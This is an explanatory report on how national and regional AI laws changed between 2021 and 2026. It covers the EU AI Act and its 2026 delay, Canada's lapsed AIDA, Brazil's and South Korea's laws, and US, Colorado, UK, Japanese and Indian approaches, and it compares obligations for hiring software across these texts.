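# How the global trend on horizontal AI laws shifted from 2021 to 2025

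## General AI laws and the bills of 2021 to 2024

A horizontal, or general, AI law is a single statute that sets rules for artificial intelligence across all sectors of the economy. The European Union proposed one in April 2021, and its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Canada, Brazil and South Korea drafted general AI laws in the same years, and many lawyers and officials expected other countries to follow. In 2025 the trend shifted away from such laws. Canada's bill lapsed, the United States revoked its main executive order on AI, Britain put off a bill it had promised, Japan and India chose rules without penalties, and the EU moved to delay and trim its Act. South Korea's law still took effect in January 2026, and Brazil's bill remained before its Congress.

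The usual alternative to a general law is sectoral regulation, in which the existing regulator of each field, such as medicine or finance, makes and enforces the rules for AI in that field.

Discussions of "horizontal law" often conflate scope with force. Scope is whether a text covers every sector or only one. Force is whether it binds people on pain of a penalty or is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and statutory duties that carry no penalty for non-compliance. Canada's medical device rules are binding on the makers of AI devices but cover only one sector, while a national code of AI ethics may cover every sector without being binding. A government can therefore drop binding rules and still pass a general statute, or reject a general statute and still fine firms under narrower ones. Soft law was the common choice worldwide. The law professor Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory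 Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU opted for binding rules. The EU, Canadian, Brazilian and Korean texts are all general in scope but differ much more in force.

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Firms spread the rules by applying them everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper to run than several, and governments spread them by copying the EU's text.

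People expected the EU's AI rules to influence other countries because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had done so. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU, and its fines go up to 4% of worldwide turnover, so multinationals could not ignore it. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018. Governments also had a trade reason to adopt similar rules, since personal data flows freely from the EU only to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* lists Canada's adequacy status as part of the background to the bill, which contained Canada's proposed AI law. Like the GDPR, the EU's AI proposal covered foreign firms that sell into the EU and tied fines to worldwide turnover.

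### The EU's AI Act

On 21 April 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It presented the proposal as the first legal framework on AI anywhere, one that "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The proposed law was risk-based, meaning that its duties grew with the harm a use of AI could do. It sorted uses into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk.

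In its top tier, the proposal banned subliminal manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. It also barred police from using live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions.

Most of the text dealt with high-risk systems. These included AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, and stand-alone systems in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. The maker of such a system had to manage its risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system adequately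 accurate and secure. Before selling it, the maker had to put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. In most of the eight areas, makers could do this check themselves. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request, would give firms a recognised way to show that they complied. This approach comes from product-safety law, which is why so much of the work falls on makers before a system reaches the market.

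Limited-risk systems carried transparency duties, which required telling people when they were talking to a chatbot, exposed to an emotion-recognition system or looking at a deepfake. Minimal-risk systems carried no new duties. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* and the draft it accompanies set three levels of fine. A firm that broke a ban or the data-quality rules could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4%, and giving false information to authorities carried fines of up to €10 million or 2%.

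Three years of negotiation changed the 2021 draft considerably, as the marked-up text in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) shows. The largest addition was a set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which the 2021 draft had not included. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their products; large language models are the main example. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires their makers to document the model, inform the firms that build on it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Lawmakers also added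 bans, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The top fine rose to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the penalties chapter reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, but it now covers only the banned practices. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell to €15 million or 3%.

The Act took effect in stages. According to SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), a copy of the relevant article, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after its publication. The Official Journal published it on 12 July 2024, so it entered into force on 1 August. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but an amending regulation of 2026 postponed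 both dates.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, a package mainly about privacy. It covered only the private sector. Anyone responsible for an AI system had to work out whether it was "high-impact", Canada's term for high-risk. If it was, they had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister about any material harm.

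The Library of Parliament explains that the cabinet, rather than Parliament, would decide what counted as high-impact, through regulations made after the bill passed. Those regulations would also define "material harm", set up the scheme of administrative penalties and supply most of the detail of the required measures. The Act would take effect on dates set by cabinet order. In a March 2023 debate recorded on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament who found the drafting circular asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

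The bill itself set the penalties. A company that breached the main duties could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater. Separate criminal offences covered building AI with personal information that the builder knew came from a crime, and knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm. Those carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of revenues, and individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

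In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, offered a long set of amendments. His letter, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), reports that a request for more clarity was the most consistent feedback on the bill. The amendments put a list of seven high-impact classes into the Act itself:

- employment decisions, including recruitment
- decisions on whether to serve a person, at what price and in what order
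- biometric identification, and judgments of behaviour or state of mind
- content moderation and ranking on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The cabinet could still change the list after considering factors such as whether another law already regulated the use well enough. Champagne's text also split the duties between those who make a system available and those who manage its operations. It moved investigation from the minister to an AI and Data Commissioner, partly because critics saw a conflict of interest in a ministry that both promoted and regulated the industry. It also created duties for general-purpose systems, including a requirement, absent from the high-impact rules, that a qualified third party assess compliance before release.

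These changes brought AIDA much closer to the EU's Act, an aim stated openly in the letter. The comparison in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that they left the fines unchanged. Nearly every clause still relied on regulations, so a firm reading the amended bill would have learned whether it was covered, but only roughly what it had to do. AIDA lapsed with Bill C-27 in January 2025 without becoming law.

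### Brazil's PL 2338/2023

Brazil's bill grew out of the work of a commission of jurists that the Senate had appointed to draft an AI law. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it in 2023, and a temporary committee with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur rewrote it. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the log of the bill, lists amendments numbered up to 244. The Senate approved the rewritten text on 10 December 2024, with four senators recorded against, and shelved seven other AI bills the same day. The text then needed the Chamber of Deputies' approval.

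Tersandro Vilela's report on the vote describes four levels of risk: excessive, high, medium and low. The bill banned excessive-risk systems, such as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes. A system's risk level depended on its context. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da Inteligência Artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low-risk for unlocking a phone and high-risk for mass surveillance in public places.

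Brazil's bill required an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, a documented study of how a system could harm people's rights and how its maker or user would limit the damage. This resembled the EU's Act, but the Brazilian bill put more weight on the people affected by a high-risk system's decision, who could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. It also gave authors a right to payment when firms trained commercial AI on their work. The maximum fine was 50 million reais for each infringement. Paula Guedes, of a Brazilian coalition of digital-rights groups, told Brasil de Fato that the text guaranteed the minimum for safe use of AI.

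### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024. Some accounts date the law to January 2025, when the government promulgated it. Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that both main parties overwhelmingly supported the law, only weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and been impeached.

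South Korea's Act is as much an industrial policy as a regulation. Its chapter on developing AI technology and industry has 14 of the 43 articles, and its chapter on ethics and trust has ten, according to an outline in the Vietnamese legal journal *Pháp luật và Phát triển*. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, calls South Korea the first country to combine a national strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework in one AI statute.

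The regulatory part bans nothing, but it defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in one of ten listed areas, plus any that a presidential decree adds. In the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the listed areas include nuclear facilities, drinking water, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. Businesses must tell users in advance when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and must manage the risks of high-impact systems. Foreign firms above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country. The Act encourages businesses to have high-impact systems certified but does not require outside audits, and it caps fines at 30 million won, about US$20,000. Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill*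 gives the cap as 3 million won, which must be an error, since the dollar figure beside it matches 30 million.

### One product under four texts

Suppose a firm sells an employer software that ranks job applicants for a shortlist. All four texts treat this as a serious use. The EU and Brazil call it high-risk, and South Korea includes employment assessments in its definition of high-impact AI. AIDA as introduced in 2022 left the software's status unclear, but the 2023 list begins with recruitment.

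| Text | The software's maker | The employer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted | Manage risks; check training data for bias; document the system; build in logs and human oversight; complete a conformity assessment and register the system before sale | Follow the instructions; assign trained people to oversee it; keep logs; tell applicants and workers' representatives | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
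| Canada's AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | Assess likely harms; reduce them and test the measures; show that the system is reliable; write a manual; keep records | Assess and reduce risks in use; oversee it; take user feedback; publish a description; stop and report after serious harm | C$10 million or 3% of gross global revenues, whichever is greater |
| Brazil's PL 2338/2023, Senate text | Assess the impact on rights; test the system; reduce discriminatory bias; document it | Share in the impact assessment according to its role; explain decisions; provide human review | 50 million reais per infringement |
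| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Determine whether the tool is high-impact; notify users; manage risks; be able to explain results; provide human supervision; keep documents | Probably nothing, if it only uses a tool it has bought | 30 million won |

The columns for the maker look alike, and the differences are in the other columns. A firm that had prepared for the EU's Act would already have done most of the work needed to comply with the other three.

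One difference is in the protections job applicants get. In the EU, an employer must tell applicants that it uses an AI system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Brazil's bill would have added human review. Canada's AIDA would have given applicants only a description of the system on a public website, with no individual notice.

The Korean Act's duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. An employer that buys a ranking tool for its own hiring looks more like a "user" under the Act's definitions, and users have no duties. Under AIDA, whether the employer had an operator's duties might have depended on who hosted the software, because those duties belonged to whoever managed its operations.

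The texts differ less on outside checks than one might expect. South Korea requires no audit, and the EU lets the maker of hiring software assess its own product. The EU's Act also generally does not require private employers to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that it requires of public bodies. Canada's Commissioner could have ordered an independent audit, at the company's expense, only with reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules or was about to.

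The laws differ in force mainly through their fines. The EU's fixed ceiling is several hundred times South Korea's. South Korea also fines a business only if it fails to notify users, fails to appoint a required local representative, or disobeys a government order to stop or correct a violation. A maker that neglects its risk management therefore pays nothing unless it defies such an order. Even in the EU, the negotiations left the hiring-software firm less exposed to fines than it was under the 2021 proposal, when poor training data alone could have cost it €30 million or 6% of turnover. The €35 million tier would apply only if the software did something banned, such as inferring applicants' emotions from video interviews.

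### How observers read the trend at the time

When AIDA appeared in 2022, *The Dawn of AI Law*, by the large Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, described legislators as following "a global trend" that had gathered momentum in the United States and the EU, and as ready to move from policy frameworks to hard law. In the parliamentary debates of March 2023, recorded on openparliament.ca, a member read out a similar assessment that Canada was "not alone", since AIDA came after the EU's AI Act and the American Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 (both still bills at the time). According to the same passage, AIDA was far less prescriptive than the EU's text.

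By November 2023, the Canadian government was citing alignment with other countries as a reason to legislate. Champagne argued in his letter that businesses wanted definitions that matched those of major trading partners, and that failing to act would make Canada unattractive to investors. Two years later, governments were using the need for investment to argue against such laws.

European officials were confident when the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, called it an "effective, proportionate and world-first framework" in a statement carried by EU Reporter. South Korea's vote for its own AI law that December seemed to support his view. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim told clients that the country would become the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive legal framework for AI, and Foley & Lardner wrote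 that the new law "could set the tone for other countries to follow suit".

The expectation was reasonable, but it rested on few cases. At the end of 2024, only one general AI law with heavy penalties, the EU's AI Act, was in force, and most of its duties did not yet apply. South Korea had also passed a general AI law, but its fines were very small for a large company. Brazil's bill had passed one of two chambers, and Canada's was still in committee two and a half years after its introduction.

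## The United States, Canada, Britain, Japan and India take other routes, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, none of these five countries had a general AI law in force at national level, and only Canada had a government bill for one before its national parliament. The United States relied on a presidential order. Britain had promised a bill, but only for the most powerful models. India had not proposed a general AI law. Japan passed its first in 2025, without penalties. The American state of Colorado had enacted a general law with binding duties, but replaced it before any of them took effect.

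### The United States: an order that a successor could revoke

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly gave federal agencies instructions with deadlines. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models adversarially. The Department of Homeland Security had to incorporate an existing voluntary risk framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and agencies would then take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory.

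The order's main demands on companies rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping novices make biological weapons. Developers had to report their training plans, the results of their adversarial tests, and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

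Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the duty applied above 10²³ operations. Developers had to disclose their test results, but the reporting rules did not require models to meet any standard before release.

Unlike a statute, an executive order directs the executive branch using powers the president already has, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Congress had passed no comparable law that would have stayed in force after the revocation. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that created broad powers to regulate AI. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017,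 but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence acts.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to his notice to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. In a fact sheet issued that day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat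 to private innovation and American technological leadership.

Some safeguards remained for the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House budget office issued a memorandum in April 2025 telling agencies to speed up their use of AI and put risk management practices in place.

### Washington against the states

States had been passing their own AI laws because there was no federal one. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in their budget bill. The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

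On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI moratorium from the budget reconciliation bill. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with the Republican Marsha Blackburn, said that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". In the same statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she looked forward to a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. The senators agreed that states should keep their powers, but this is weak evidence that they wanted a national law with duties on firms.

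Trump returned to the matter on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a process for identifying "onerous" state AI laws, challenging them in court and restricting federal funds for states that keep them. Those funds include broadband grants, according to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

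The order also began work on federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides conflicting state laws. The proposed pre-emption would exempt some areas, including child safety and the states' own purchase and use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*. But a president cannot strike down a state law by order. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, so the order's immediate pressure on states came from the threat of lawsuits and lost grants.

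### Colorado's general law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI law on 17 May 2024. Supporters called it the country's first "comprehensive AI law", according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Like the EU's Act, it was risk-based, and it applied to systems that help make important decisions about people. It mainly required firms to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that a firm had taken reasonable care if it followed a list of steps, including an impact assessment, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

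The duties were due to apply from 1 February 2026. In an August 2025 special session, the Colorado legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May.

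Colorado's House of Representatives passed the 2024 law by 41 votes to 22. It passed the replacement by 57 to 6, and the Senate did so by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Goodwin traces the rewrite to worries about over-regulation, which also lay behind Trump's campaign against state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the legislation, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

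| | 2024 law, never applied | 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems; any AI meant to interact with consumers must also be disclosed | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None in this law; other discrimination law still applies |
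| Developer | Document the system; publish a summary of its systems and how it manages their risks; report discrimination risks to the attorney general | Document intended uses, training data and limitations; tell deployers about material updates |
| Deployer (the firm using the system) | Run a risk programme; complete an impact assessment; review the system every year | Give notice of the system's use; explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision; keep records for three years |
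| Person affected | Correct wrong data; appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Correct wrong data; human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must first allow 60 days to fix a fixable violation |

The new law still applies across sectors. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excludes advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention, among other uses.

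The new act would cover the hiring software in the earlier example, because its definition of material influence includes ranking. An employer would have to tell applicants about the software and explain its role to those who were rejected. A rejected applicant could then ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and does not simply defer to the software. Canada's AIDA would have given that applicant much less. But the preventive duties are gone, so neither the maker nor the employer has to assess in advance whether the software discriminates. If it does, the applicant must rely on existing discrimination law, and the new act only settles how to divide fault between the two firms.

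The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 kept the January start date and included an assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business federation, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such an assurance is not binding, and asked that businesses get at least twelve months after the final rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reported in *A view from DC* that the date was unchanged as of 20 November and that California's rules on automated decisions would start on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the Colorado law's start.

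### The White House accord

The Trump administration eventually asked AI developers for safety measures, but through a voluntary agreement. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?* Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

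The accord's outside auditing goes further than the reports that Biden's order required from developers. But the accord depends on the companies' consent, while Biden's order used a statute to compel the reports. The accord also covers only a few large developers, so the maker of a hiring tool has no duties under it.

### Canada: a bill lapses and does not return

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, lapsed without a final vote in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation closes a session and ends government bills that have not passed. The government had not withdrawn AIDA, and a later government could have introduced it again.

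Mark Carney's government, which won the election that April, put less emphasis on regulating AI. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in his first speech in the post, in June 2025, that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy would benefit from AI. According to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, he wanted to scale up Canadian AI companies and speed up AI adoption, especially by small and medium-sized businesses. His regulatory work would concentrate on data protection and privacy. He said the old bill was "not gone", but that the government had to re-examine it.

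Solomon's main argument was that the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation", and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister behind the 2023 amendments, had also cited Canada's place among its trading partners, but to argue for AIDA. Canada still depended on larger markets, but Solomon took a different view of where they were heading, although the EU's Act was by then in force.

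Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 included no plan for a general AI law. Ministers have instead returned to the privacy part of the old package through Bill C-36. A company selling hiring software in Canada must still obey privacy and human rights law, but no federal AI statute requires it to assess or document its product.

### Britain: a narrower promise, repeatedly postponed

Britain had relied on sectoral regulation since 2023. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to add legislation for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain postponed this legislation, which would have applied to a handful of companies, but it did not abandon a general AI law because it never had one.

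Ministers put the bill off in early 2025. That June they postponed it by at least another year to prepare a wider bill that would also cover copyright. By March 2026 there was still no bill.

In a speech that October, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, pointed to the government's ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to the expertise of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. The same month, the government turned to a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure on protecting networks and essential services, but still offered no separate AI bill.

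In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. No law guarantees the institute access to a model before release, requires developers to report serious incidents, or lets the government halt a dangerous deployment. The committee called for legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

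Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials feared that even creating a regulator could make the institute lose its early access to American systems.

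American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and the institute gets early access to them only because the firms agree to it. The committee cites this weakness as a reason for Parliament to make that access compulsory, while Reynolds cites it as a reason to avoid provoking the firms. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

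The EU has required makers of the most powerful models to test them since August 2025, which gives Byrne's position some support. But a company would lose far more by leaving the EU's market than by leaving Britain's, and the EU's example does not show whether firms would keep sharing unreleased models with a British institute that had become part of a compulsory system.

### Japan and India: general scope without penalties

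Japan relied on voluntary guidelines for business until its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The government said it needed the law because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many of its people felt uneasy about the technology. It wanted to encourage innovation and respond to risks, while relying mainly on existing laws to address harmful uses.

The Act is horizontal because it applies to AI in every sector, and to public bodies and universities as well as businesses. It is also soft law, with no banned uses, risk categories or fines. Under Article 7, businesses should try to use AI actively to make their work more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and then give businesses guidance and advice.

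If Japanese officials found that hiring software was treating applicants unfairly, they could investigate and advise its maker to change it. A maker that ignored the advice would face no penalty under the Act but might be liable under other laws. The cabinet adopted a basic plan for AI under the Act in December 2025.

India decided against even a soft statute. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, set out principles for all sectors and advise against a separate AI law for now, based on an assessment of the risks at the time. The guidelines say that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many harms, and that the government can amend those laws where it finds gaps.

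The ministry used that option in February 2026, when it amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated audio and video that could pass for real. The amendment also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content to three hours after an official order. These rules are binding, and a platform that breaks them risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. They cover only one use of AI, and India still has no general AI law.

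## The European Union, South Korea and Brazil keep their general laws and bills, 2025 to 2026

The European Union and South Korea kept the general AI laws they had passed in 2024, and Brazil kept its bill before Congress. But the EU postponed the core duties of its Act by a year or more, South Korea delayed its fines, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies put off its vote.

### The EU drops its AI Liability Directive

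The AI Act lets authorities fine a firm, but it does not entitle an injured person to damages. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help such people sue. A claimant normally has to prove that a firm was at fault and that its fault caused the harm, and much of the evidence is in the firm's own records. The directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a summary of the proposal's progress. The directive also contained a "presumption of causality", which a firm could rebut.

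A rejected job applicant who sued the maker of biased hiring software could have asked the court for the maker's test records. If the records showed that the maker had neglected its duties, the court could have presumed that the neglect led to the rejection, unless the maker showed otherwise.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it in October. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator, called the plan a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). But in May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) also argues that the proposal's prospects were already poor before American officials criticised EU regulation in the winter of 2024–25.

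A revised Product Liability Directive gives some victims another way to claim compensation. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it makes producers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

### From "no pause" to a delay

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act, covering both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models, according to Euronews (2025). The next day Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any grace period and said "there is no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August.

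On 19 November the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties after all. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that the harmonised standards were late, as were many of the national authorities and assessment bodies meant to run the system. Without standards, each firm would have had to decide for itself what counted as adequate training data, for example, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

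The Commission therefore wanted to tie the start of the duties to the standards. The duties would have applied to the listed uses, such as hiring, six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and to AI in regulated products twelve months after. If the support never came, the duties would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

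The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept those two dates but removed the mechanism. Firms now know exactly when the duties start, and they get the longest delay the Commission had proposed even if the standards are ready early. When negotiators reached their deal on 7 May 2026, the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) defended the new timetable as a way to have standards in place before the duties start.

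The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and in its announcement the Cypriot deputy minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply six days later.

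| | AI Act, 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after support is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after support is ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage firms to do so | Firms must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
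| Systems in a listed use that the maker judges not to be high-risk | Maker registers them in an EU database | No registration | Maker registers them, with less information |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements to be added |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for generators already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
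| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The final law also lightened some duties not shown in the table. Companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized can now use simplified technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. The Commission can lift duties in the AI Act that overlap with product-safety law where that law already gives equal protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrows the definition of "safety component", which is part of the test for whether AI inside a product is high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

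The ban on sexual images and a parallel ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material both came from the Parliament and the Council. A developer breaks the bans if it sells a system for making such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system and the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The maker of a general image generator can therefore stay within the law by filtering requests and fixing the failures it learns of. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make the banned material.

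### Simplification or deregulation

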